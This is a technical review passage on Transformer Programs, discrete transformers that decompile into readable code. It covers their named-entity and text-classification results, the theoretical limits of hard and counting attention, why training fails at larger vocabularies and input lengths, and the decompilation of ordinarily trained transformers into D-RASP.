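The distinction is especially hard in this dataset because a city or country often stands for its sports team. In *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) give the example of Philadelphia, which counts as an organization when it means a team. They found that 32% of the organizations in the test set appear in sports results such as "France 0 Italy 1". The clue there is the number after the name, which a head that attends one word back cannot use. Lai-Dang and colleagues list a similar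 error, in which the model labels "Apple Inc." as a location despite the "Inc." after the name.

### Reading the learned word groups

These are some of the most common words for several values of `Var3`, including the 3 in the example above:

| Value | Words |
|---|---|
| 0 | German, television, Foreign, newspaper |
| 1 | the unknown token, Johnson, Morris, Service |
| 3 | at, AT, In, Saturday, match, At |
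| 5 | during, leader, quoted, manager, came |
| 6 | Akram, TORONTO, BALTIMORE, BOSTON |
| 9 | Australia, France, Spain, England |
| 10 | Netherlands, Finland, countries, Kurdish |

Value 9 looks like a group of countries, but the Netherlands and Finland have value 10. Value 3 includes prepositions, but also "Saturday" and "match", so a name after "match" gets the same push toward B-LOC as a name after "at". Summarizing the rule as "a name after a preposition is more likely to be a place" would therefore be wrong.

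Value 1 is easier to explain. It groups the unknown token with the surnames Johnson and Morris, perhaps because many rare words in news articles are surnames. Training rewards groups that help predict the labels, whether or not a person could name those groups.

With 10,000 words and 32 values, the average group has about 312 words. Someone who sees only the first few can easily misjudge a group, and knowing the exact rule requires the full list.

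### How much of the score comes from context

Friedman and colleagues take the program's lead over the per-word baseline as evidence that it learned to use context. The lead could also come from the GloVe vectors, which the baseline did not have. Agarwal and colleagues tested how well different kinds of information work on CoNLL-2003:

| Information available to the model | F1, counted by word |
|---|---|
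| The word, looked up in the training data | 67.7 |
| The word's GloVe vector | 77.2 |
| The surrounding words only | 59.8 |
| The word and its surroundings | 91.0 |

A simple classifier given one GloVe vector at a time, without context, scored about ten points above the lookup table. The Transformer Program beat its own lookup baseline by nearly the same margin. The comparison is imperfect because Agarwal and colleagues scored individual words instead of whole names. However, the two lookup baselines work in nearly the same way and scored 67.7 and 66.2, so the difference in scoring may not matter much.

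The program uses some context, since the classifier gives substantial weight to heads that read neighboring words. Names outside the vocabulary all become the same token, so the program can only tell them apart by context. Training a Transformer Program without attention heads would show how much these heads add, but Friedman and colleagues do not report such a test.

CoNLL-2003 favors models that rely on the words themselves. Agarwal and colleagues found that 64.6% of the words in test-set names also occur in training-set names. On Wikipedia text, where only 41.6% did, their lookup table's score fell to 39.8 and their full model's to 63.6.

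Even people often can't identify a word's type from context alone. Agarwal and colleagues took 200 sentences on which their context-only model had failed, hid a word in each, and asked people to guess its type. The majority answer was right for only 23.5% of them. The best models therefore have to combine the word with its context. The program's score is close to what a model can achieve from the word alone.

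### Comparison with other taggers

Taggers built on networks pretrained on large amounts of text score above 90 on CoNLL-2003. *NameTag 3* (Straková and Straka, 2025) reports 91.6 for spaCy, a widely used language toolkit, 94.1 for the NameTag 3 tagger, and 94.6 for the best published system it is compared with. The Transformer Program scores 76.1, which is 23.9 points short of a perfect score, about four times NameTag 3's shortfall of 5.9.

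Pretraining on large amounts of text explains only part of this gap. Floquet and colleagues also trained a tagger on the CoNLL sentences alone, without GloVe vectors, and it scored 80.7. The full model of Agarwal and colleagues was a recurrent network based on a 2015 design. It started from GloVe vectors, as the program did, and scored 91.0 by word. The standard transformer in the 2023 comparison, which scored 70.5, was therefore a weak baseline. It had at most three layers and the same limited vocabulary as the program.

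Mistakes in the dataset are also too few to explain the gap. *CoNLL#* (Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos, 2024) describes a plateau in the top scores, which is partly due to faulty labels. *CleanCoNLL* (Rücker, 2023) corrected 7.0% of the labels, and the best systems then reached 97.1. These errors make it hard to rank taggers that score between 92 and 95, but a score of 76 is far below that range.

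The program scored slightly higher than a large language model that was only prompted. Straková and Straka gave DeepSeek-R1 70B five examples, and it reached 74.0. Five examples can hardly convey all of the dataset's conventions, such as when a city counts as an organization, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better at reading text.

### Text classification

For text classification, Friedman and colleagues allowed up to 64 words per text and set the cardinality to 64. The model averages the final variables over all the words, and a linear classifier turns the average into a score for each class. Because the classifier is linear, the score for class $y$ is the average of the scores of the $N$ individual words:

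$$s_y=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_y(i).$$

One can therefore see how each word affects the classification. Without attention heads and lookup tables, the program would be a bag-of-words method, which ignores word order and uses only which words occur and how often.

For comparison, Friedman and colleagues used naive Bayes, a bag-of-words method that adds up the evidence from each word separately. The four datasets are TREC (questions on six topics), MR (positive and negative movie reviews), Subj (objective and subjective sentences) and AG News (news on four topics). The table gives accuracy in percent, followed by the program lengths from 2025.

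| Model | TREC | MR | Subj | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, 2023 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| Standard transformer, 2023 | 88.6 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 91.7 |
| **Transformer Program, 2023** | 85.6 | 77.9 | 93.0 | 90.8 |
| Standard transformer, 2025 | 83.4 | 75.9 | 90.9 | 89.1 |
| **Transformer Program, 2025** | 84.2 | 77.1 | 92.3 | 90.3 |
| Adaptive Transformer Program, 2025 | 83.6 | 77.9 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
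| Lines, Transformer Program | 5,520 | 3,972 | 3,065 | 1,881 |
| Lines, adaptive version | 827 | 773 | 1,954 | 1,790 |

In 2023 the program beat the bag-of-words model by 0.1 points on MR, 0.4 on Subj and 1.2 on AG News, although only the program used GloVe vectors. The standard transformer did slightly worse than the bag-of-words model on MR and Subj. Good results on these datasets are therefore poor evidence that a model can use word order.

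In the 2025 rerun, the original program beat the standard transformer on all four datasets, mainly because the standard transformers scored 1.3 to 5.2 points lower than in 2023. Lai-Dang and colleagues did not include a bag-of-words baseline, and the 2023 baseline scored higher than their run of the original program on MR and Subj.

The adaptive version shortened the TREC program by 85% and lost only 0.6 points of accuracy. Many of the rules in the longer program may have contributed little to its accuracy.

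TREC is the only dataset where the program clearly beat the bag of words, by 10.8 points, and an example from Friedman and colleagues suggests why. The example is a question that begins with "how many people" and belongs to the class "number". The word "world" appears later, and its own variables favor "location". But an attention head in the second layer copies a variable from an early position, usually the first or fourth, to later words. At "world" it writes a 7, a value shared by "how", "when", "year", "people" and "date", among others. The classifier treats this 7 as evidence for "number".

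The head in effect counts an early word such as "how" again at later positions. This helps because the start of a question often indicates what kind of answer it needs. A bag-of-words model gives "how" the same weight wherever it occurs.

### No decompilable language model so far

A language model predicts the next word of a text. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a transformer language model that converts completely into readable code. The most recent study of Transformer Programs, which Lee and colleagues released in October 2026, includes no English text, and the Discrete Transformer of Zhang and colleagues works on sequences of numbers. Lai-Dang and colleagues leave text generation to future work because their design cannot produce outputs of varying length, which translation requires.

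In principle, a Transformer Program could be trained to predict the next word, since it can already use a causal mask and one could feed each predicted word back in as input. But its classifier would be much larger. The named-entity model has 23 categorical variables with 32 values each, so its classifier needs 736 weights per label, or 6,624 for the nine labels. With the same variables and 10,000 possible next words, the classifier would need 7.36 million weights.

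Next-word prediction also depends on context much more than the tasks in this section do. A tagger's input includes the word it has to label, and a classifier's input is the whole text, so both can do fairly well by learning what individual words usually indicate. A language model has to predict the next word from only the words before it.

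## What discrete attention and lookup tables can express

A Transformer Program can fail at a task either because no choice of gates, predicates and tables solves it, or because training doesn't find one that does. This section covers the first possibility, which proofs and hand-written programs can settle without training. Friedman and colleagues attribute most of their programs' failures to training, but also note that hard attention is less expressive than ordinary attention.

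### Why hard attention cannot compute parity

Theorists usually study yes-or-no questions about strings of any length. Two standard examples, for strings of 0s and 1s, are parity (is the number of 1s even?) and majority (are there at least as many 1s as 0s?).

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a transformer with hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads cannot compute parity at every length. When the input is long enough, one can fix 10% of its symbols, or any other fraction above zero, so that the transformer's answer depends on at most $c$ of the others, where $c$ does not grow with the length. If $c$ is 50 and the input has 1,000 bits, 900 bits are still free, but at least 850 of them have no effect on the answer. Flipping one of those changes the parity but not the answer, so the transformer must be wrong either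 before or after the flip.

The proof relies on each head reading only the position with the highest score. Fixing a few symbols that score highly makes the heads read those positions and ignore nearly everything else. Hahn repeats this layer by layer. The result holds however the transformer encodes positions and whatever its feed-forward layers compute. It doesn't apply to questions that a single symbol can settle, such as whether a string contains a 0, because one head can look for a 0.

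Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022) proved a more general limit in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*. They showed that every question a hard-attention transformer answers correctly at all lengths is in the class AC⁰. This class contains the questions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can answer with a fixed depth and a number of wires that grows at most polynomially with the input length. Parity, majority and bracket matching are outside AC⁰, so hard-attention transformers cannot solve them at all lengths.

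The proof relies on how little information hard attention can gather at one position, since each head copies a single existing value. With four heads in each of three layers, a position holds at most $5^3=125$ copied symbols, along with their positions and the input length. For an input of length $n$, writing these down takes a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, which small circuits can process. A head that averages can instead summarize any of the $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ positions.

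Even within this limit, two layers of hard attention with one head each can recognize palindromes of any length. The first head compares each symbol with the symbol at the mirrored position, and the second looks for a mismatch.

### An exact description: star-free languages

AC⁰ is only an upper limit. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) identifies exactly which languages one version of hard attention can recognize. In this version, each position reads from one position to its left or right but never from itself. There are no position numbers, so this restriction is the only source of information about order.

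A language here is a set of strings. It is star-free if one can build it from single symbols by joining strings, combining sets and taking complements (all the strings not in a set), without an operation for unlimited repetition. The strings ab, abab, ababab and so on form a star-free language because they are exactly the nonempty strings of a's and b's that don't start with b, end with a, or contain aa or bb. The set of strings with an even number of 1s is not star-free.

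The proof uses B-RASP, a dialect of RASP whose variables are all true or false. Yang and colleagues translate between these transformers and B-RASP programs in both directions, so every transformer of this kind has an equivalent program that works at all lengths. They also showed that adding layers always increases what these transformers can express. In the usual setup, where each head reads the nearest of the best matches to its left, finding $k$ a's in a row while ignoring any c's between them takes $k$ layers.

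If positions can also attend to themselves, these transformers can no longer distinguish ab from aab. Adding position codes makes them more expressive. For example, with codes that alternate between odd and even, a transformer can check whether a string of a's has an even length. These transformers still cannot compute parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd), because the 1s can be anywhere in the string.

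### What counting adds

Averaging attention can compute majority and recognize correctly matched brackets of one type (Dyck-1). *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) proves that transformers with this kind of attention cannot go beyond TC⁰, which extends AC⁰ with gates that compute majority.

C-RASP, the counting language from the section on correctness, shows what ordinary softmax attention can do with counts. Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, designed it so that every program compiles into a standard transformer with a causal mask, with no limit on input length and no position codes. Majority takes three lines:

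```
ones     = number of 1s so far
zeros    = number of 0s so far
majority = (ones >= zeros)
```

In the compiled transformer, a head spreads its attention evenly over the start token and all the symbols so far. For the input 1101, the 1s get 3/5 of the attention and the 0 gets 1/5. Both fractions have the same denominator, so comparing them gives the same result as comparing the counts.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that C-RASP still cannot express parity, even with extra rules about positions that repeat at regular intervals or lie a fixed distance apart. Intuitively, this is because parity changes with every additional 1, while the result of comparing a growing count with a threshold changes only once.

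Counting is also worse than hard attention at some tasks. Yang and Chiang suspect that C-RASP without position rules cannot detect two a's in a row, which B-RASP does easily. Even with position rules, C-RASP cannot determine whether the last letter other than e is a b. A hard-attention head can do this by reading the nearest earlier letter that is not an e. Transformer Programs have both kinds of head, so they can combine their strengths.

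### Which limits apply to Transformer Programs

These theorems concern inputs of every length, but a Transformer Program accepts inputs only up to a fixed length, so none of the theorems rules out parity on eight bits, or on 800. A large enough Transformer Program can compute any function on inputs of bounded length, because lookup tables with two inputs can act as logic gates and attention heads can bring together values from any two positions.

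Categorical heads alone can compute the parity of eight bits in three layers, each with one head and one lookup table. In the first layer, each position reads the bit one place to its right, and the table outputs 1 if the two bits differ. The next two layers do the same with the previous layer's results, reading two and then four places to the right. If that place is past the end of the input, the head reads the start token instead, which counts as 0.

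| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Input** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **After layer 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **After layer 2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **After layer 3** | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Position 1 now holds 0, the correct parity of the whole input, which has four 1s. A sixteen-bit input would need a fourth layer, and each further doubling of the length would need one more.

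Hao and colleagues show that programs with only categorical heads and a fixed number of layers and heads cannot compute parity at every input length, however large their predicates and tables become. This holds even with a different program for each length, because the theorem allows the input to encode its length in any way.

A numerical head removes this limit because it adds up matches instead of copying one value. For inputs of maximum length $N$, one head can count the 1s, and a table with $N+1$ rows can record which counts are even, so a single layer is enough for any $N$. C-RASP cannot do this because it has no table with a separate answer for every count. For majority, the table takes the number of 1s and the number of 0s as inputs, so it needs $(N+1)^2$ rows, or 81 for eight bits.

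The star-free theorem does little to characterize any individual Transformer Program, because every finite set of strings is star-free and a program with a maximum length can accept only finitely many strings. The program's position numbers also let it distinguish neighboring copies of the same symbol, so it makes little difference whether a position may attend to itself.

### Rules written one position at a time

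In B-RASP, "copy the previous token" is a single rule in which each position reads the nearest position to its left. This works for inputs of any length. A Transformer Program usually lists the rule one position at a time, as in the bracket program shown earlier, whose list stops at position 15.

A person reading this list would expect position 16 to read position 15, but the program has no entry for position 16. Doubling the number of positions from 16 to 32 would add 16 rows to the predicate, each with 32 options, so there would be $32^{16}$, or about $10^{24}$, ways to complete it. Only one of these continues the pattern, but all of them give the same answers on inputs of up to 16 tokens, so examples of those lengths cannot determine which one is right.

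*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* can guarantee, under an idealized model of training, that programs behave correctly on longer inputs if their position rules depend only on short distances or repeat at regular intervals. "One place to the left" is such a rule, but a list of position pairs does not state it as a rule. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses C-RASP with such rules to predict which tasks ordinary transformers can extend to longer inputs. A later section covers this subject.

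Transformer Programs can copy the previous token without listing positions, but this takes an extra layer. A lookup table in the first layer writes the same value at every position. In the second layer, a head uses this value as both query and key, so every position matches every other. The head attends to the nearest match, so with a causal mask each position reads the one before it. The rule would hold at any length, although the network would still need a coordinate for each position. Training does not favor this version over one that lists positions, because both give the same answers on the training data.

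A fixed vocabulary causes a similar problem. A head that matches identical letters has a separate entry for each letter, and none for a letter added later. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), C-RASP also assumes a fixed vocabulary. An extension called C\*-RASP can test whether two symbols match without listing them.

### Why "less than" is awkward

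One way to sort a list is to count, for each number, how many others are smaller. RASP can do this with one `select`. A Transformer Program allows only one matching key value per query value, so for a 5, a head can count the 4s or the 3s, but not both.

With eight possible numbers, a direct solution needs seven numerical heads. The first matches each number with the number that is one lower, the second with the number that is two lower, and so on. For a 5, the first five heads count the 4s, 3s, 2s, 1s and 0s. The last two have nothing to count, but every query value must match something, so they match a symbol that never occurs. Lookup tables then have to add the seven counts two at a time, which takes three layers.

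Comparing the two numbers is difficult only when they are at different positions. If they are at the same position, one lookup table can compare them by listing all $k^2$ pairs.

### What hand-written programs cost

Lee and colleagues wrote a program by hand for each of seven tasks to show what the architecture can represent. Here $V$ is the number of different symbols and $n$ is the number of digits in each number to be added.

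| Task | Layers | Categorical heads per layer | Numerical heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversal | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sorting | 3 | 0 | $V$ |
| Dyck-1 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Dyck-2 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Addition | $n+2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Frequency ranking | 2 | $V$ | $V$ |

These sizes are sufficient, but nobody has proved that they are necessary. The table also leaves out the size of the lookup tables and the number of variables each one reads.

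The sorting program counts each symbol and keeps a running total instead of using "less than". For cbab, the counts of a, b and c are 1, 2 and 1, and the running totals are 1, 3 and 4. The first place therefore gets an a, the second and third get a b, and the fourth gets a c.

Addition needs many layers because a carry can travel through every column. A column produces a carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, passes on any incoming carry if they add up to exactly 9, and stops it if they add up to 8 or less. In 47 + 53, the units produce a carry and the tens pass it on, which gives 100. In 46 + 53, both columns add up to 9 and no carry starts, so the answer is 99. The program uses $n$ layers to pass carries along and two more for the remaining steps.

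Addition probably requires fewer layers than this. Computer hardware often combines the states of neighboring columns in pairs, then in groups of four, and so on. Attention heads and lookup tables could do the same, so the number of layers would grow with $\log_2 n$ instead of $n$.

For two-digit numbers, the hand-written program has four layers, as many as the largest models in the main search by Lee and colleagues. But the program pads both numbers to the same width, while the trained models had to handle numbers of different lengths, so the program does not prove that a trained model of that size could represent a perfect solution.

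Six layers may also be more than Dyck-1 needs. Its C-RASP program nests one count inside another, and Yang and Chiang's construction uses at most one transformer layer per level of nesting. Two layers are therefore enough for bracket strings of any length. But their transformer compares counts directly, while a Transformer Program has to list the comparisons in lookup tables.

Frequency ranking needs only two layers, but its lookup table is very large. The heads find how often each symbol occurs and, to break ties, where it first appears. One table then maps these values and the output position to the correct symbol. The table has roughly $N^V$ rows, where $N$ is the sequence length and $V$ is the number of symbols. With six symbols and a length of eight, including the start token, that is about 262,000 rows, not far below the 335,922 possible inputs. At a length of 16, it is almost 17 million.

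Each table in the models Friedman and colleagues trained takes only two variables as input, so none could represent this table. A program built from two-input tables would have to combine the counts and positions in stages, using more layers or more tables. Lee and colleagues did not work out how many it would need.

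## Why longer inputs and larger vocabularies defeat training

Most of the programs described so far work on inputs of at most eight tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of eight. Doubling both the input length and the vocabulary size makes training fail on some tasks, even when a short program that solves the task would fit in the network.

### Accuracy at twice the size

Friedman and colleagues trained Transformer Programs on the RASP tasks at three sizes. The vocabulary size and maximum length were both 8 at first, then they raised the length to 16, and then the vocabulary too. At each size they searched over the number of layers and heads and kept everything else the same, including the number of examples. On most tasks accuracy fell moderately with longer inputs and further with the larger vocabulary. Standard transformers lost much less accuracy, and in the hardest setting they were more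 than 50 percentage points ahead of the programs. They did better on nearly every task except the two histogram tasks, where the built-in counting heads may have helped the programs.

Lai-Dang and colleagues ran the same test on their adaptive version. Its token accuracy on reversal was:

| Vocabulary | Maximum length | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 99.99% |
| 8 | 16 | 83.11% |
| 16 | 16 | 59.35% |

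At 59.35% accuracy per letter, very few strings are entirely correct. If the errors were independent, a ten-letter string would have about a 0.5% chance of being entirely correct. Sorting did better, with 87.6% accuracy at the largest size. Lai-Dang and colleagues also report that their sorting programs beat standard transformers, which is surprising given the 2023 results. They used fewer training examples than the 2023 work, which may have hurt the standard transformers more than the programs.

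Oosterlaar and colleagues trained the original design at maximum lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40, with five runs for each task and length. They used the layer and head counts that had worked best at length 8, or at length 16 for the bracket tasks. As the inputs got longer, histogram accuracy fell only slightly, but the reversal models failed to learn even the training examples. This rules out overfitting, where a model does well on its training data and badly on anything new.

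### How fast the options multiply

A predicate has $k^2$ entries, a lookup table for two categorical variables has $k^2$ rows, and there are $k^k$ possible predicates. The last column below gives the memory for one predicate's scores, at four bytes per score.

| $k$ | Predicate entries, or table rows | Possible predicates | Memory per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 256 bytes |
| 16 | 256 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 kB |
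| 32 | 1,024 | 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 4 kB |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 10⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | 400 MB |
| 50,000 | 2.5 billion | about 10²³⁵'⁰⁰⁰ | 10 GB |

The vocabulary in the last row is roughly the size of GPT-2's. Training also stores a gradient for every score, and Adam keeps two running averages for each, which brings the total to 40 GB per head. A model with two layers of eight heads each, like the best one for named entities, would need 640 GB for its predicates alone.

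A standard transformer avoids this because its heads take embeddings as input. In the original transformer, each head's query matrix has 512 × 64 = 32,768 weights, whatever the vocabulary size. Only the embeddings and the final layer grow with the vocabulary, and they grow linearly rather than quadratically. Similar words can also have similar embeddings, so what a head learns about one word carries over to others. In a predicate, each value has its own row, and the model has to learn every row separately.

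For English text, Friedman and colleagues encoded each word as several small variables, which keeps $k$ at 32 or 64. But a head then reads only one of those variables at a time, so it cannot match a whole word in one step.

Memory therefore explains why nobody gives one variable 50,000 values, but it cannot explain the drop between 8 and 16, where a predicate takes only a kilobyte. Computing time is not the obstacle at these sizes either. Lee and colleagues estimate that their main search of 2,160 runs took 260 to 415 GPU hours, or about 7 to 12 minutes per run.

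The number of possible inputs grows much faster than the tables do. In the version of reversal and sorting that Lee and colleagues use, the limits of 8 on vocabulary size and input length include special tokens, which leaves five ordinary symbols and lists of up to six. That makes only 19,530 possible inputs, about as many as the 20,000 examples requested for a standard run. Limits of 16 likewise leave 13 symbols and lists of up to 14, which makes about 4 × 10¹⁵ inputs. A collection of rules of thumb can be enough at the small size because the training data covers so much of the domain, but the same number of examples covers almost none of it at the larger size.

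That may well explain part of the decline in sorting, but not the failure on reversal, where longer inputs made even the training examples too hard to learn.

### Setting parts of the solution by hand

To find out what goes wrong, Friedman and colleagues trained a two-layer network with a vocabulary size and maximum length of 16 on reversal, and gave it a head start using the hand-written solution described earlier. In that solution, one head copies the end token's position, a lookup table subtracts each token's own position from it, and a second head reads the letter at the resulting position.

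They divided the solution into five parts: the gates and the predicate of each head, and the gates that choose the table's inputs. They set some of these parts to the correct values, started the rest at random, and trained the whole network for 100 epochs. The table's contents and the classifier's weights always started at random. The results table shows the token accuracy of the resulting programs for three seeds.

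| Parts set correctly at the start | Token accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2%, 23.6%, 24.1% |
| All five | 99.9%, 99.9%, 80.8% |
| All but the lookup table's gates | 95.1%, 94.1%, 95.3% |
| All but the first head's predicate | 99.1%, 83.9%, 78.2% |
| All but the first head's gates | 35.5%, 44.1%, 41.8% |
| All but the second head's predicate | 37.9%, 40.3%, 18.5% |
| All but the second head's gates | 17.1%, 13.7%, 20.2% |

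With all five parts in place, two of the three runs learned the subtraction table almost perfectly. If the length limit includes the start and end tokens, strings have up to 14 letters and the table needs 105 different rows, compared with 21 at the smaller size. A lookup table of this size is evidently learnable, but attention is harder to learn.

Friedman and colleagues conclude that training fails if even one attention component starts at random. This slightly overstates their results, because when the first head's predicate started at random, one run reached 99.1% and the other two stayed far above the 24% baseline.

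This predicate is easier to learn, plausibly because training can fix its rows one at a time, and each correction improves the answers. Each row belongs to one token, and every row has to match the end token. Once the row for b is right, every position that holds a b receives the correct length, even if the row for c is wrong.

The second head's predicate has no such gradual path, because each number must mean the same thing in the predicate as in the lookup table. Suppose the table writes 7 both for requests for the letter at position 3 and for requests for the letter at position 4. The predicate's row for 7 can match only one position, say 3, so every request for position 4 gets the wrong letter. The fix is to write 9 for those requests and match 9 with position 4. But if the row for 9 currently matches position 12, changing only the lookup table replaces one wrong letter with another.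 Changing only the row for 9 has no effect, because the table never writes a 9. Neither change helps without the other, so gradient descent isn't pushed toward either.

This is a local optimum of the same kind as the ring of bits that Gaunt and colleagues studied. Early in training, the high temperature gives every option some weight, so a weak gradient toward the joint change may still exist, but it fades as the temperature drops. When Friedman and colleagues set the second predicate by hand, they fixed the meaning of each number in advance, so the table could learn its rows one at a time.

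Gates are even harder to learn because a single gate changes what a head reads at every position. The second head can read four variables (the token, the position, the first head's output and the table's output), so its three gates have 4³ = 64 possible settings, few enough for a person to try them all. Gradient descent found no working setting in any of the three runs, and accuracy was lower than when nothing was set by hand. A network that starts entirely at random can apparently settle on a crude method that is right about 24% of the time, while a network with four correct parts does worse than that if its last head cannot use them.

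Larger models have many more gate settings. In the best published reversal model, each categorical head in the third layer makes three choices from 14 variables, which gives 2,744 settings per head. Extra heads may still help, because each one is another chance to start near a useful setting. Oosterlaar and colleagues found that extra heads improved accuracy more often than extra layers did. Spare gates and wires also made a solution easier to find in the TerpreT experiments.

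Weiss and colleagues showed that ordinary transformers with the same layout, two layers with one head each, can learn to reverse much longer strings, so the layout does not explain why a Transformer Program fails to learn reversal at length 16. The weights in an ordinary head can move gradually from one attention pattern to another and stop anywhere in between. Huang and colleagues also found that small transformers trained in the ordinary way often contain simple RASP programs, which suggests that gradient descent can reach such programs when nothing forces its choices to become discrete.

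### Remedies that did little

Lee and colleagues tried several changes to the training procedure, described in earlier sections. On frequency ranking, the adaptive design, a temperature lowered in three cycles, and a larger training set each worsened results for all five seeds. On addition, combining an entropy penalty with longer training and more data improved results only slightly and unevenly.

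They also tried position coupling on addition. It gives related tokens the same position number, such as the units digits of both numbers and of their sum. Average token accuracy fell slightly, from 91.61% to 90.87%, and the one seed that benefited had been the weakest. This may seem surprising, because position coupling could let a head in a Transformer Program find the matching digit with a simple rule about positions.

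The result for more data is hard to explain. After removing duplicates and setting aside a test set, the larger request left 40,500 training examples instead of 16,200. With the same batch size and number of epochs, training took about 20,000 steps instead of 8,000, so the temperature fell more slowly per step, which is supposed to help. Larger samples might contain a different mix of easy and hard inputs, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

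Six-layer models were trained on the bracket tasks because the hand-written programs for those tasks have six layers, but none of the ten models solved its task, so matching the programs' depth was not enough. The programs may need wider lookup tables than the trained networks had, so these runs do not prove that the networks could represent a perfect solution.

None of these experiments went beyond 16 tokens, and the frequency-ranking inputs had at most seven symbols. So training is already difficult when a predicate has only a few dozen or a few hundred entries. The changes that helped, particularly on addition, were mostly to the choice of training examples.

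### Other ways to search

The sparsemax transition of Lai-Dang and colleagues is the main attempt so far to improve discrete optimization in these models. On its own, it slightly lowered accuracy on the "most frequent" task. The newer gradient estimators described in the section on training, such as ReinMax and its successors, do not appear to have been tried on Transformer Programs.

Zhang and colleagues use the same transition in their Discrete Transformer, but store each variable as one real number. A larger range of values therefore adds no rows to a predicate or table, which removes the growth with $k$. Training must still select which variables the model reads. They report that spare heads and feed-forward networks can enlarge this search and make training less stable, and that lowering the temperature more slowly reduces the problem. They also warn that tasks that combine information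 from many positions may need more layers as inputs get longer, because each head in their model copies only one value.

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* reports that lowering the temperature too quickly also badly damaged accuracy in a related program learner. Removing Gumbel-Softmax sampling from the network that proposes programs reduced accuracy on new combinations of familiar operations from 97% to 76%, and removing it from the network that runs them reduced accuracy to 5%. A much slower schedule would be easy to test on Transformer Programs at length 16, although the frequency-ranking result above is a reason not to expect much improvement.

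Searching for programs without gradients gives very different results on longer inputs. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* uses trial and error to find programs in C-RASP, the counting language described earlier. For each of 18 formal languages, the search used 1,000 labeled strings of up to 100 symbols, with a fifth of them set aside for testing. It found a program with a perfect test score for 14 languages, and no search took longer than about 90 seconds.

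Long inputs cause few problems here because a C-RASP program does not grow with input length. "The number of opening brackets so far" is one expression at any length, whereas a Transformer Program that copies the previous token usually needs an entry for every position. The search also considers only programs with a small, fixed number of rules. Part of the difficulty with long inputs therefore comes from how Transformer Programs represent positions, and a better optimizer would not remove that part.

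The comparison is limited because these programs only answer yes or no about a whole string. C-RASP rules produce counts and truth values. Reversal requires copying letters from one position to another, and C-RASP has no operation for that.

### Is optimization the main obstacle?

Friedman and colleagues argue that for many of the tasks, a person can write a Transformer Program with perfect accuracy, but training fails to find it. This argument is convincing as long as the hand-written program would fit into the network that failed to learn the task.

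For reversal, the networks in the 2023 search were large enough to hold the solution, which needs two layers with one categorical head each. The experiment with preset parts confirms that such a network can hold the solution and often keeps it once it has it. Model size also seems sufficient for double histogram, since one of five identically sized models reached a perfect score and the others lost accuracy during annealing.

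For sorting, it is less clear whether the failures at vocabulary size 16 come from training or from a network that is too small. Lee and colleagues' handwritten program uses one numerical head per layer for every number that can occur. A vocabulary of 16 with three special tokens leaves 13 numbers, so the program would need 13 numerical heads in each layer. The 2023 models had at most four. A program that needs fewer heads may exist, but no one has written one to show that these models were large enough.

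For frequency ranking, size alone is a serious problem. The lookup table in the hand-written program is already very large at length 8. With a maximum length of 16 and 14 ordinary symbols, it would need about 7 × 10¹⁶ rows, which is more than any training method could fill from examples. Of the original seven tasks, this one also had the lowest accuracy in both the main 2023 results and the 2026 evaluation by Lee and colleagues.

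The two explanations also overlap. A task that needs more layers and heads has more parts that must all be right before any of them is useful, and the reversal experiment shows that gradient descent does badly with even five such parts. Starting from a known solution and leaving out one part at a time would show, for each task, whether the network is too small or gradient descent fails to find the solution. Friedman and colleagues ran that experiment only on reversal.

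## Decompiling transformers that were trained in the ordinary way

The constraints on Transformer Programs make training much harder, so it matters whether they are needed. Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers in the ordinary way, then rewrote them as programs in a dialect of RASP called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP) and removed everything that barely affected the answers. The resulting programs were often only a few lines long, mainly when the network also worked on inputs longer than those in training.

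### From weights to D-RASP

D-RASP has the same basic operations as RASP, but `select` returns real-valued scores instead of 0s and 1s. `aggregate` turns these scores into weights with softmax and takes the weighted average, so attention can spread over many positions, as in an ordinary transformer.

The translation relies on the residual stream being a sum. Let $t_i$ and $p_i$ be one-hot vectors for the token and the position at place $i$, and let $E$ and $P$ be the matrices that hold their embeddings. The stream starts as $Et_i+Pp_i$, so a first-layer attention score splits into four terms:

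$$(Et_i+Pp_i)^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,(Et_j+Pp_j)=t_i^\top A_{tt}\,t_j+t_i^\top A_{tp}\,p_j+p_i^\top A_{pt}\,t_j+p_i^\top A_{pp}\,p_j .$$

Here $A_{tt}=E^\top W_Q^\top W_K E$, and the other three matrices have the same form. Because the vectors are one-hot, each term looks up a single number. $A_{tt}$ is a table with a score for every pair of tokens, and $A_{pp}$ has one for every pair of positions. Each term becomes one `select` in the program. The program doesn't use the coordinates of the residual stream, which have no meaning of their own.

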